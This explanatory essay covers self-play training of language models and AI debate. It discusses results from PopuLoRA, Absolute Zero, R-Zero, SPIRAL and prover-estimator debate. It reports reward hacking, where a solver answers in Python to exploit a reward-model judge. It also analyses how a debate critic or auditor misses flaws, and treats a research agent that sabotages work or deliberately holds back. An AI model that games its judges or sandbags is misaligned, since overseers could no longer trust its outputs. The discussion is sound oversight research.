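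The method that succeeds draws its opponents from a population that improves. It keeps a table with a probability for each decision. It repeatedly draws two players from the table, has them play and keeps the winner. It then uses the winners' decisions to set the new probabilities. With high probability, this finds perfect play in a number of games that grows no faster than n² log³ n. The best previous bound was n⁵ log² n. Players master the last challenge first and work backwards. Challengers keep asking both questions in the part already mastered, so mistakes there can still lose games.

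The method occasionally replaces a winner's decision with a random one to keep both questions in use. When a decision has two options, the chance of replacement is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one option in the table. This chance is highest when the population is evenly divided and close to zero once the population has settled on one option. In experiments, random replacement reduced the average number of games needed from 106,000 to 55,300 in the game of challenges, and from 648,000 to 313,000 in noughts and crosses. The theorem covers only a much weaker version of this replacement.

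The proof concerns one repetitive game and a table of probabilities, not a neural network. The opponents in the proof also come from a single population playing itself. The result therefore supports keeping variety within one lineage at least as much as training separate lineages.

Once a population has found an equilibrium, random changes can also make it lose it. In *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms* (Benford and Lehre, 2025), a population keeps an equilibrium if a fixed share γ of all pairs of opposing players stays there for a time that grows exponentially with the population's size. One of the methods they analysed compares k candidates by their worst result against k opponents. In zero-sum games it keeps a strict equilibrium if random changes leave a selected pair intact with a probability above

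γ / (1 − (1 − γ)ᵏ)².

With ten candidates and a share of one-quarter, this probability is about 0.28. No selection method can give the guarantee for strategies written as long bit strings if the probability is below γ, here 0.25, so this method is close to the best possible.

In a strict equilibrium, a player who deviates does strictly worse. This isn't true of the random mixture in rock-paper-scissors, so the guarantee doesn't cover games where good play requires bluffing or mixing moves. It also applies only once a sizable share of the population has reached the equilibrium, so a single player that discovers perfect play could still disappear.

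### Language models as teachers and students

Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026), in *PopuLoRA*, trained one population of language models to write programming problems and another to solve them. All the models shared one frozen network with 7 billion weights, and each had its own adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights. A Python interpreter checked the answers.

A teacher received 1 minus the share of the student's attempts that succeeded, or nothing if they all failed, so that it had no incentive to set impossible problems. A student received 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in the wrong format. If a nonzero share ρ of the attempts succeeded and all were in the right format, the two average rewards summed to 0.5 + 0.5ρ. The total rises as problems get easier, so this isn't a zero-sum game and the minimax argument doesn't apply.

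When a single model both wrote and solved the problems, it soon solved nearly all of them. The problems became simpler, and by step 100 some only asked about a program that multiplied a number by three. With four teachers and four students, problems grew more complex, and the students' success rate rose and fell as each side adapted to the other. Every ten steps, the system replaced the weakest quarter of each population with altered copies or combinations of the strongest.

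The table shows average scores on ten tests of programming and mathematics, and on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent problems from programming contests. Where there are two numbers, the first is for teachers and the second for students.

| Training | All ten tests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.8 | 14.3 |
| One model in both roles | 42.3 | 16.5 |
| One teacher, one student | 44.9 / 45.4 | 16.6 / 17.3 |
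| Four teachers, four students | 44.9 / 45.5 | 27.1 / 27.4 |
| Eight and eight, half the steps | 42.6 / 42.5 | 21.1 / 20.9 |

A single teacher and student gained as much overall as the larger population, so separating the two roles seems to have mattered more than adding members. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also attribute the gain mainly to this separation. The larger population did much better than the pair on LiveCodeBench but slightly worse on average on the other nine tests. The overall gain of about 3 points is no larger than the spread in the single model's own scores. Separation helped most clearly by keeping the problems from becoming trivial.

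### Costs, relatives and shared mistakes

Training and comparing a pool of opponents takes a lot of compute. Each new member in PSRO requires a complete round of reinforcement learning, and comparing members requires many more games. A pool of 50 has 1,225 pairs, so playing 500 games per pair takes 612,500 games. Sharing most of the weights between members reduces training time. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained eight adapters in about 80 hours, compared with 61 hours for one, on the same hardware.

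A pool can also fill up with past versions of the learner. Ananda Kumar gave his Exploding Kittens programs fixed opponents and added snapshots of the learner during training, which gradually crowded out the fixed opponents. In one recipe, the learner almost stopped meeting its only fixed opponent within the first 3 per cent of training. Another recipe guaranteed fixed opponents a minimum share of games, and their share never fell below half of all games. This recipe produced the three programs described earlier, which did best against outsiders but poorly against the other trained programs. The same pool without the guarantee gave the worst results against language models.

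Population-based training carries a similar risk, because each copy of a strong agent replaces a different agent. Random changes to the copies slow the loss of variety, but they don't bring back a style that has disappeared.

The most serious limit is that the whole pool may share a mistake. Suppose each of 20 opponents has a 10 per cent chance of discovering how to exploit it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent, if they learn independently, but only 10 per cent if they are so alike that they all succeed or fail together. Different training runs aren't necessarily independent, since they may share a starting network, method or data source.

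*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes a related problem in language models, where a generator and an evaluator that share weights tend to have the same biases. All the teachers and students in *PopuLoRA* share a frozen network, so they may well have the same misconceptions. But the Python interpreter marks a wrong answer as wrong even if all eight models would have accepted it. If another copy of the same network did the marking, adding more teachers and students wouldn't necessarily expose the mistake.

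## What happens when language models train against themselves?

Researchers use "self-play" to describe two kinds of language-model training. In one, two copies of a model compete in a zero-sum game with fixed rules. In the other, a setter writes problems and a solver tries to answer them, as the teachers and students did in *PopuLoRA*. The minimax argument applies only to the first kind, because a setter and a solver can often gain or lose together.

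### How task-setters earn their reward

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained one language model both to set tasks and to solve them. Each task consists of a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. The solver sees two of these and has to work out the third. A Python interpreter runs the program to find the true output and later checks the solver's answer. Training also raised average scores in mathematics, which the models had not practised, by 10.9 points for a general model with 7 billion weights and by 15.2 points for a version that already specialised in code.

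*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to questions in ordinary language. It starts from one base model but trains the setter and the solver as two separate models. It has no interpreter to check answers, so the solver answers each question several times and training treats the most common answer as correct.

In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) used one model as both setter and solver for everyday requests. A reward model, a network that predicts which answers people would prefer, scored each reply. In the basic version, the setter received the negative of the solver's average score, which made the game zero-sum.

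The table compares the setter's reward under each method, leaving out penalties for format and repetition. In *Absolute Zero*, "success" means the share of answers that are correct; in *R-Zero*, it means the share that match the most common answer; and in Language Self-Play, it means the average score. The *R-Zero* formula is the version given in *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026).

| Solver's success | Basic Language Self-Play | *Absolute Zero* | *R-Zero* |
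|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Not possible |
| 1/8 | −1/8 | 7/8 | 1/8 |
| 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 7/8 | −7/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

*R-Zero* gives the setter the highest reward when half of the solver's answers agree. If fewer than half agree, a slightly easier question raises both players' rewards. If more than half agree, an easier question raises the solver's reward but lowers the setter's. Zhao and colleagues also wanted tasks of moderate difficulty, but their formula, which *PopuLoRA* also uses for teachers, gives the highest reward for the hardest task that the solver gets right at least once. Both players benefit from avoiding impossible tasks.

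The exact target success rate may not matter much. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) gave the *Absolute Zero* setter a reward that peaked when the solver succeeded half the time. The final validation accuracy was 2 per cent lower than with the original reward formula.

### Text games against a copy

The games in *SPIRAL*, by contrast, are truly zero-sum. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion weights on Kuhn poker, a three-card game, in several ways and compared the resulting average scores on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

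| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Against a fixed Mistral model | 29.6 |
| Against a fixed Gemini model | 33.4 |
| Imitating a larger model's winning games | 37.4 |
| Against itself | 43.4 |

The model that trained against Gemini won none of its games at step 16 and 62.5 per cent at step 384. Liu and colleagues conclude that it had learned to exploit a fixed opponent instead of learning to reason. It may also have started slowly, as Pollack and Blair's networks did against a strong opponent. Either explanation is a reason to train against an opponent of equal strength.

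The self-play model won between 50.9 and 52.3 per cent of its games against the version from 16 steps earlier. A model that had almost stopped learning would score about the same, though Liu and colleagues take this as evidence of a steady challenge. Matches against an outside opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, are better evidence of progress. After training on all three games, the model's win rate rose from 18 to 54 per cent at noughts and crosses, from 22 to 54 at Kuhn poker and from 16 to 33 at negotiation. However, the instruction-tuned version of the same model, which was trained to follow requests but not to play these games, won 53, 49 and 46 per cent.

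Training on all three games raised the average reasoning score to 44.5, and results from three random seeds differed by about half a point. Ordinary reinforcement learning on maths problems with known answers raised it to 46.0, so simple games such as noughts and crosses and a toy version of poker came surprisingly close. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model learned habits useful in both settings. By the end of training, it worked through cases one by one in 72 per cent of the sampled games and 71 per cent of its maths solutions, as classified by another language model.

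But models with more prior training gained much less. A Llama model already trained to follow instructions gained 2.0 points, and a model that had already learned reasoning from a stronger model gained 1.4. So the games may mostly have drawn out abilities the 4-billion-parameter model already had.

### When both players stopped reasoning

Liu and colleagues repeated the training without the running averages described earlier, which adjust the reward for each role's usual result. The model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and it sometimes replied with just the word "bet". Its maths score fell from 35 to 12 per cent at around step 150. With the averages in place, its reasoning settled between 1,300 and 1,500 characters.

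The effort contest described earlier does not explain why the reasoning shrank, although this looks like two identical players giving up on thinking and remaining evenly matched. That contest had an equilibrium at low effort because effort reduced a player's payoff, but the reward here included no penalty for length. The only pressure to be brief was a limit of 8,192 tokens per response, and the reasoning shrank far below that.

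The running average can't have changed the players' incentives either, because subtracting a constant from the reward leaves the average update unchanged. Suppose a model gives one response with probability p and another with probability 1 − p, and a single weight controls the choice. Training multiplies each reward by the slope of the log-probability of the response, which is 1 − p for the first response and −p for the second. Adding a constant b to every reward changes the average update by

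b × [p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p] = 0.

Subtracting a role's average reward from each of its rewards affects only the noise in the updates. If a role earns 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and wins 80 per cent of its games, its average reward is 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 from each reward reduces the average squared reward from 1 to 0.64, which makes the updates less erratic.

Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to this noise, and the size of their updates did swing wildly before falling almost to zero after step 200. But this explanation seems incomplete. In the run that kept the averages, the first player's share of wins was at most 62.4 per cent at the checkpoints they list. At that share, the adjustment reduces the average squared reward by only about 6 per cent. However, individual games may have been more lopsided, or the run without the averages may have become so.

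Whatever started the collapse, the model lost its learning signal once it gave the same short reply every time, because its samples then contained nothing better to reinforce. A match against a checkpoint from before the collapse would show whether reasoning still won games. If it did, the players were missing wins that neither had any reason to give up. This is the closest case to falling effort in language-model self-play, but the evidence points to unstable training rather than a truce between the players.

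### A quality score for both players

Some runs of Language Self-Play degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when code clearly didn't help. This is judge hacking, or winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of being right. The setter's reward did nothing to discourage it, since a different request would raise that reward only if it lowered the solver's score.

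Kuba and colleagues therefore added a quality score. A frozen copy of the original model rates each exchange from 0 to 7, with one point for each item on a checklist, such as whether the request is clear and whether the reply answers its main points. Both players receive this score on top of their competitive reward. The competitive rewards still cancel, but the two players' total rewards now add up to twice the quality score, so both gain from sensible requests and useful answers. The researchers found that, with this change, training could continue more or less indefinitely.

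Kuba and colleagues measured a modest benefit when they had GPT-4o compare each trained model's answers with the original model's. The original would win a third of its comparisons against itself and tie or lose the rest.

| Training | Share of wins |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on existing requests | 40.9% |
| Basic self-play | 40.1% |
| Self-play with the quality score | 40.6% |
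| Ordinary training, then basic self-play | 40.0% |
| Ordinary training, then self-play with the quality score | 43.1% |

The first three results are too close to rank. The quality score made a clearer difference when self-play followed ordinary training. These experiments used a more reliable reward model than the one that rewarded Python answers, so they don't directly test whether the quality score prevents that failure.

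The quality score also comes from a language model, which can be biased. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, tested judges on 150 pairs of answers in which length, formatting or a confident tone might mislead them. GPT-5.1 chose the better answer 54 per cent of the time without written criteria, barely above chance, and 75 per cent of the time with them. A checklist like the one Kuba and colleagues used should therefore help, but a solver could still learn to exploit the judge's remaining errors.

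### Filtering tasks or changing the reward

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the stability of self-play depends more on the reward or on which tasks enter training. One model with 4 billion weights played both setter and solver. The setter wrote a Python function and an input, and the solver predicted the program's output. A filter admitted a task to the training pool only if the program ran without error and produced the same output twice. With the filter off, any readable task could enter.

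The researchers also varied the rewards. One version of the solver's reward was 1 for matching the true output and 0 otherwise. The other depended only on agreement among the solver's 16 answers, so an answer shared by k of them received k/16. The setter's reward was 1 minus the solver's success rate, measured against either the true output or the setter's own proposed output.

The table shows accuracy at the end of training in Python and in a toy language with 15 arithmetic and logical operations. Before training, the model scored about 14 per cent in Python and 53 per cent in the toy language.

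| Filter | Setter's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Python | Toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Truth | Truth | 71% | 61% |
| On | Truth | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Truth | Truth | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Own claim | Truth | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Truth | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

With the filter on, the model learned Python under every reward the researchers tried, even when the solver earned its reward only by agreeing with itself. The model lost almost all its Python ability under each of those rewards when the filter was off.

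A reward for agreement can reinforce wrong answers. If ten of the 16 answers give the same wrong output and six give the right one, each wrong answer earns 0.625 and each right one 0.375, so training makes the wrong answer more common. Once all 16 agree, every answer earns 1 and the group is tied. In the unfiltered Python runs, the solver was nearly always unanimous and wrong within about 200 steps, with its agreement score almost 100 percentage points above its accuracy.

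The filter doesn't show the solver which answers are right, so it is less obvious why it prevents this. A likely reason is that a program that runs reliably has only one output. Careful attempts to trace it tend to reach that output, so attempts that agree tend to be right. A broken program has no right output, so attempts can agree only through a shared habit, which spreads if such programs fill the training pool.

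Solvers rewarded for the truth failed for another reason. Without the filter, the setter produced programs whose output depended on things the solver couldn't predict, such as the order in which Python stored items. The reward then carried little information about the solver's reasoning. In the toy language, which can't produce such programs, solvers rewarded for the truth stayed near their starting level. The toy-language scores come from only 150 questions, so the typical sampling error is about 4 percentage points. The fall to 18 per cent is far too large to be chance, but the gains with the filter on are less certain.

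Partial filtering did not always prevent collapse. Pu and colleagues let through a fixed share of the programs that failed the check. They used the setter that relied on its own claims and the solver rewarded for agreement. When 5 per cent of the failed programs got through, the gap between agreement and accuracy in training rose from 16 to 44 points, though test accuracy hardly changed. Test accuracy was still 65.1 per cent when 20 per cent got through, but only 0.4 per cent when 40 per cent did. In that last case, the average over a wider mix of tests was 32.9 per cent, slightly above its starting value of 31.3, so anyone watching only the average would have missed the collapse.

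### Why a setter that knew the truth made things worse

A setter with access to the truth sped up the Python collapse when the filter was off and the solver was rewarded for agreement. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They suggest that such a setter writes cleaner, better-structured programs, so the solver reaches unanimity faster. But they also say that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation.

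The reward formulas suggest another explanation. A setter with access to the truth gets the most reward from tasks the solver gets wrong, and rewarding agreement does the most harm on those tasks because the most common answer is likely to be wrong. A setter that relies on its own claims can get a high reward by misstating the answer to an easy task, so its reward depends less on finding the solver's real mistakes. But in the toy language, the setter with access to the truth ended with the better solver, at 38 per cent against 18, so the effect may not be general.

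Neither player has an incentive to leave the collapsed state. If the solver's answers all agree but are wrong, the solver earns 1 for agreement, and a setter that has the correct answer earns 1 for defeating it. If the answers all agreed and were right, the solver would still earn 1, but the setter would earn nothing. The pair's total reward is therefore 2 when the solver is always wrong and 1 when it is always right. The solver's errors can benefit the setter without lowering the solver's own reward only because the game isn't zero-sum.

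Even with the strict filter, the model eventually stagnated. It learned quickly for 160 steps, then improved more slowly by reusing old tasks until about step 440, by which time fewer than 1 per cent of the setter's proposals were entering the pool. Letting in some failing programs didn't help, even late in training. When the researchers relaxed the filter to 5 per cent after step 150, accuracy at step 500 was 48.1 per cent, compared with 68.6 per cent under the strict filter.

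### Different words for the same problem

Li and colleagues found that reworded versions of the same problems had spread through the questions in *R-Zero*. For instance, a problem about 35 chickens and rabbits with 94 legs would lead to the same two equations as one about 35 motorcycles and cars with 94 wheels.

The *R-Zero* setter is penalised for questions that share wording with others in the same batch. The penalty fell during training, which made the questions look more varied. But it didn't count repeats from earlier batches or the same problem in different words. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare new questions with the most similar earlier ones, and found that the share of repeats rose from 71 to 84 per cent. Meanwhile, the solver's average maths score rose from 42.6 to 49.1 in three rounds, then fell to 42.9 by the fifth.

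The researchers' own method, *R-Diverse*, keeps a record of past questions. It translates each question into a short program with neutral variable names, which makes the questions about rabbits and cars nearly identical. It then penalises the setter when a new program resembles an old one. It also mixes some old questions into the solver's training. The maths score kept rising for all five rounds, to 52.6, and the share of repeats fell from 59 to 53 per cent. The score was 3.0 points lower without the record of past questions, and 2.1 points lower when the method compared words instead of programs.

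The solver's success rate on each new set of questions stayed between 47 and 51 per cent, so it did not show any progress. Comparing rounds, as in the cross-play tables, showed that the solver had improved and the questions had become harder. The fifth solver answered 60.5 per cent of the first round's questions correctly, up from 47.5 per cent for the starting model, while the starting model answered only 39 per cent of the fifth round's questions correctly.

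Some of the narrowness was probably there before self-play began. Yu and colleagues asked several models for 1,000 questions each and measured the variety of the questions with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a collection contains. A hundred copies of one question score 1, and a set split evenly among ten unrelated kinds scores 10. GPT-5.5's questions scored 11.1 and DeepSeek-V4's scored 12.0, while a reference set of only 175 instructions scored 20.0. Prompting with examples drawn from across that set raised the score to 29.1. The models had done no self-play, so a setter may start with a narrow range and then narrow it further.

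### Falling variety in the model's output

Chae and colleagues measured variety by entropy, the average of −log p over the word pieces a model writes, where p is the probability it gave each one. A model choosing between two equally likely words has an entropy of 0.69, which drops to 0.06 if it picks one of them 99 per cent of the time. In *Absolute Zero* training, entropy fell for models with 3 and 7 billion weights, though it stayed higher when the model was setting tasks than when it was solving them.

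In another run, the 3-billion-weight model received no updates for its work as setter, and its entropy fell less. Chae and colleagues think that training both roles puts twice as much pressure on the same weights. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of facing a setter that adapts, because freezing the setter's training removes both. A run with the usual number of updates but a fixed set of tasks would help separate the two effects.

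A model that has found the right answer should give it consistently, so lower entropy isn't necessarily a failure. But training may also eliminate rare but useful approaches. If a model solves a problem with probability 0.02, it has an 87 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If training reduces the probability to 0.001, that chance falls to 10 per cent. Chae and colleagues found weak evidence of this pattern. The trained models did better than the originals with a few attempts per problem, but the originals did better with many. The originals' advantage was not statistically significant, so the loss may have been small or absent.

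### Which failures need an opponent?

The table matches each failure with the closest of the four conditions from the opening section.

| Failure | Closest condition | Could it happen without an opponent? |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning disappears in *SPIRAL* | Lost learning signal | Probably |
| Solver answers in Python to please the reward model | None of the four | Yes |
| Solver agrees on wrong answers | Lost learning signal, with a truce between setter and solver | Yes, apart from the truce |
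| Unpredictable programs fill the training pool | Lost learning signal | No, unless the tasks were already bad |
| Setter repeats the same skills | Narrow play | No, because it needs a setter |
| Entropy falls | Narrow play, if useful approaches disappear | Yes |

Judge hacking fits none of the four, because the solver really is getting better at the game, as measured by the reward model's scores. Kuba and colleagues have good evidence that this problem doesn't depend on an opponent. With their first reward model, higher rewards did not lead to better test results under any method they tried, including ordinary training on existing requests. Chae and colleagues point out that falling entropy is also familiar from ordinary reinforcement learning.

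None of the experiments clearly shows cycling. Li and colleagues use the word to describe how the *R-Zero* setter returns to old questions, but cycling in the sense used here would require the solver to lose skills and then relearn them. The solver's score rose and then fell, and it had not recovered by the fifth round.

That decline may have had a cause besides repetition. Yu and colleagues describe models that trained on their own answers without an opponent. Average maths scores rose from 37.1 to 40.3 for a model with 1.5 billion weights and from 45.3 to 50.6 for one with 7 billion. Both improved for three rounds, then further training added little or made them worse. The researchers blame errors that build up when a model's own answers are treated as correct. *R-Zero* also treats the model's answers this way, and it peaked after three rounds too. But *R-Diverse* used the same majority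 vote and was still improving after five, so repetition probably accounts for much of the decline.

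## Do the rules of debate rule out two weak debaters?

Several of the failures in language-model self-play arose because the setter and the solver could gain together. Debaters can't, because the judge's verdict rewards one at the other's expense. Irving and colleagues hoped that this opposition would favour honesty. If lies are easier to refute than to tell, a lying proposer should lose to a good critic, and both debaters should be honest at equilibrium. They also hoped that training would stay near such an equilibrium once it got there.

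Their example of counting prime numbers shows how a critic can expose a lie that the judge couldn't have found alone. The question is how many primes there are up to 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. The judge can add, and can test whether a single number is prime, but can't count all the primes. The proposer states the total and the count for each half of the range. If the two counts add up to the total but the total is false, at least one of the counts must be false too, and the critic says which. The proposer then splits that half in the same way. After 20 splits only one number is left, and the judge tests it.

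A critic that always picks a false half catches every false total. If one wrong pick loses the debate, a critic that picks correctly 95 per cent of the time catches only 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, of false totals over 20 splits. Honest answers win when both players are perfect, but a fairly good critic may still let most lies through.

Irving and colleagues tested whether honesty wins in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two players saw the whole image and argued for different digits, one of them correct, by revealing six pixels between them to a judge that saw nothing else. The judge, a neural network, recognised 59.4 per cent of digits from six random pixels. In the debates, the honest player won 88.9 per cent of the time if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4 per cent if it didn't. These players were untrained and chose each pixel by searching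 through 10,000 simulated continuations, with full access to the judge. The result is evidence that honesty wins between strong players, but the experiment didn't test whether training produces strong players.

### How honest debaters could forget

Irving and colleagues worry that honest debaters would forget how to expose lies. Economists study a similar problem with the inspection game, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to check. In a zero-sum version, suppose the proposer gains 1 from an unchecked flaw and loses 1 from a caught one, while the critic loses 0.1 for a needless check. The table shows the proposer's payoff, and the critic gets the negative of each number.

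| | Critic checks | Critic doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Answer has a flaw | −1 | 1 |
| Answer has no flaw | 0.1 | 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If the critic always checks, the proposer avoids flaws. But then the critic does better to stop checking, and once it stops, the proposer does better to include flaws again. At equilibrium, both players must therefore choose at random.

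Let f be the probability of a flaw and c the probability of a check. A flawed answer earns the proposer 1 − 2c on average, and a sound one earns 0.1c. The two payoffs are equal when c = 1/2.1, or 47.6 per cent. Checking earns the critic f − 0.1(1 − f) on average, and not checking earns −f. These are equal when f = 0.1/2.1, or 4.8 per cent. Even with perfect players, the critic would miss just over half of the flaws, so about 2.5 per cent of answers would contain an unexposed flaw.

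If checking did not reduce the critic's reward, the proposer would leave no flaws at equilibrium, as long as the critic checked at least half of all answers. But the critic would then earn the same whether it checked or not, so the reward would not maintain its skill at finding flaws. Cartlidge's poker players could lose the ability to read faces in the same way.

Learners may also circle the equilibrium without reaching it. The slope of the proposer's payoff with respect to f is 1 − 2.1c, and the slope of the critic's payoff with respect to c is 2.1f − 0.1. Each slope depends only on what the other player does, so nothing pulls a player back towards its own equilibrium rate. While the flaw rate is below 4.8 per cent, the critic checks less and less, and once the checking rate falls below 47.6 per cent, the flaw rate starts to rise.

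The table shows one such cycle, modeled with very small updates. In this model, each update changes the logarithm of a player's odds, p/(1 − p), in proportion to what that player gains by leaving a flaw or making a check.

| Flaws | Checks | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 48% | Checks keep falling because there is little to find |
| 4.8% | 23% | Flaws keep rising because few get caught |
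| 24% | 48% | Checks keep rising because they find many flaws |
| 4.8% | 73% | Flaws keep falling because most get caught |

Over a full cycle, the rates average exactly 4.8 and 47.6 per cent, so a long-run average would hide the swings. Larger updates make the swings grow. If the players adjust f and c directly, by η times the slope, each update multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + (2.1η)². With η = 0.1, a full turn takes about 30 updates and nearly doubles the distance. This growth continues until one of the probabilities reaches its limit.

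In a real debate, checking is a skill, and a critic that has lost it may need many games to relearn it. If the proposer makes honest mistakes in more than 4.8 per cent of its answers, the critic always has a reason to check. The risk that the critic forgets how to check therefore grows as the proposer improves. Irving and colleagues suggest training against a pool of earlier opponents, which sometimes prevents such cycles, although AlphaGo Zero did not use one.

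Harsher penalties also help in this game, because the critic receives whatever the proposer loses. If the proposer loses 10 instead of 1 for a caught flaw, flaws fall to 0.9 per cent of answers and checks to 9 per cent. In inspection games that aren't zero-sum, a harsher penalty may reduce only the checks. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) explains that the inspector checks just often enough to make crime and honesty equally profitable, so a heavier punishment means fewer checks. The crime rate stays the same because it depends on the inspector's payoffs, which haven't changed.

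Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, found the same effect in a game between a model that solves problems and another that audits its answers. Suppose the solver gains 1 point from a bad answer that passes, and ends up 2 points worse off than that if the auditor catches it. The auditor gains 1 point for each catch and loses 0.1 for each audit. By their formulas, 10 per cent of answers are bad and the auditor checks half of all answers, so 5 per cent are bad and unchecked. If getting caught instead leaves the solver 10 points worse off than passing, the auditor checks only 10 per cent of answers. The solver still gives bad answers 10 per cent of the time, so 9 per cent of answers are now bad and unchecked.

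Agarwal and colleagues also found that training doesn't generally settle at the equilibrium of their game, so they adjusted the rewards during training. This reduced false answers to programming problems by 52 per cent compared with their best baseline. Debate avoids the problem with harsher penalties only if the critic's reward mirrors the proposer's. A length penalty of the kind that Kenton and colleagues used breaks this symmetry, because it lowers the critic's reward for objecting without raising the proposer's reward.

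### From a local equilibrium to a global one

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. Part of the argument, which rests on three claims, is that training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could gain much from any change of policy, however large.

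| Claim | Proposed evidence |
|---|---|
| Models with realistic computing power could play a good equilibrium | A mathematical proof about the debate rules |
| Training has reached a local equilibrium | More training brings little improvement, and the answers look reasonable |
| The local equilibrium is nearly global | Theory about how training finds equilibria, and evidence that the debaters haven't missed better strategies |

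Under mutual mediocrity, the claim that the local equilibrium is nearly global is false. Two debaters stuck in a trap like the earlier one with moves A and B would pass the proposed test for a local equilibrium, because they would have stopped improving and their answers might look reasonable.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence for this claim. Algorithms can quickly find equilibria in games small enough to write out as a table, but debate is far too large for that. Buhl and colleagues have no good evidence that gradient training won't get stuck at a poor local solution. They suspect that debaters who deliberately hold back are the greater danger, but say this is mostly a hunch.

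Training can appear to have levelled off when it hasn't. Kenton and colleagues, who cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep their two-player training stable, point out that both players can still be changing while the win rate holds steady.

To catch a proposer that is holding back, Buhl and colleagues suggest, among other tests, freezing it and training the critic further. This could also reveal accidental stagnation, as the attacks on KataGo did. In the inspection game, a proposer frozen when 24 per cent of its answers have flaws gets an average reward of about 0.05 against a critic that checks 48 per cent of answers. If the critic learned to check every answer, this would fall to −0.16. However, if the proposer's reward doesn't fall, the critic may be stuck too.

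*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that learners can approach an equilibrium in games with as many moves as language. It studies players with low regret, meaning that no single fixed strategy would have done much better over the games they played. If both players in a zero-sum game have low regret, their average play approaches an equilibrium. But the method assumes an oracle that can find a best response to a slightly randomised record of the opponent's play, and two stuck debaters lack such an oracle. The result also concerns average play, so the latest checkpoint could still come from the worst point of a cycle.

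### What prover-estimator debate asks of training

The proof that a good equilibrium exists depends on the rules of the debate, and the original rules have a known weakness, which is that they allow what researchers call obfuscated arguments. Suppose a proposer claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the claim is false. The proposer then divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. The critic knows that at least one of these subclaims is false, but would have to factor the number to find it, which no known method can do in a reasonable time.

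Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, have the critic estimate the probability that each subclaim is true, which is easier than finding the false one. If one subclaim in ten is false and the critic has no idea which, it gives each a probability of 90 per cent. The proposer then picks a subclaim and says whether the critic's estimate is too high or too low. If the proposer can't find the flaw either, it gains nothing on average by saying "too low", because it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time. The debate continues with the chosen subclaim until the judge can decide directly.

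These rules work only for stable arguments, in which small errors in the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. Suppose a claim is true if most studies support it. If two-thirds of the studies do, a quarter of those would have to be flawed to overturn the majority. If each study has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance of a wrong conclusion is at most 4 per cent. If only 50 of 99 studies support the claim, one flawed study is enough to overturn the majority, and the chance of a wrong conclusion could be as high as 50 per cent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use ρ for the number by which the chance of a flaw is multiplied to get these limits, which is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second.

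Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest proposer with stable arguments can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) per debate, where d is the number of levels of subclaims. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 1/256, or about 0.0039. If only a share s of the proposer's answers are right, a good enough critic can limit its average payoff to roughly s/256, so a proposer that is right 80 per cent of the time would earn at most about 0.0031. They conclude that researchers can tell from the proposer's payoff whether training has succeeded.

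That conclusion requires a good critic. The theorem guarantees that for every proposer there is a critic that can enforce the limit, but not that training will find it. The proof constructs this critic with a procedure that requires the true answers, so nobody could run it on questions too hard to check. Against a weak critic, a lying proposer could earn well over 0.0039. A low payoff is therefore a useful warning, but a high payoff shows success only if the critic is already close to a best response.

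The equilibrium guarantee also requires great precision. In the same example, it keeps the proposer's errors below 5 per cent of questions only if both players are within 0.00004 of the best payoff they could get. It also requires that all but about one question in 25,600 have a stable argument, and that the proposer be able to answer every subclaim on all but about the same share of questions.

The guarantee applies to a leader–follower equilibrium, in which the proposer commits to a policy and the critic then finds its best reply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the critic several times for each update to the proposer. Researchers have since tried to train language models under these rules.

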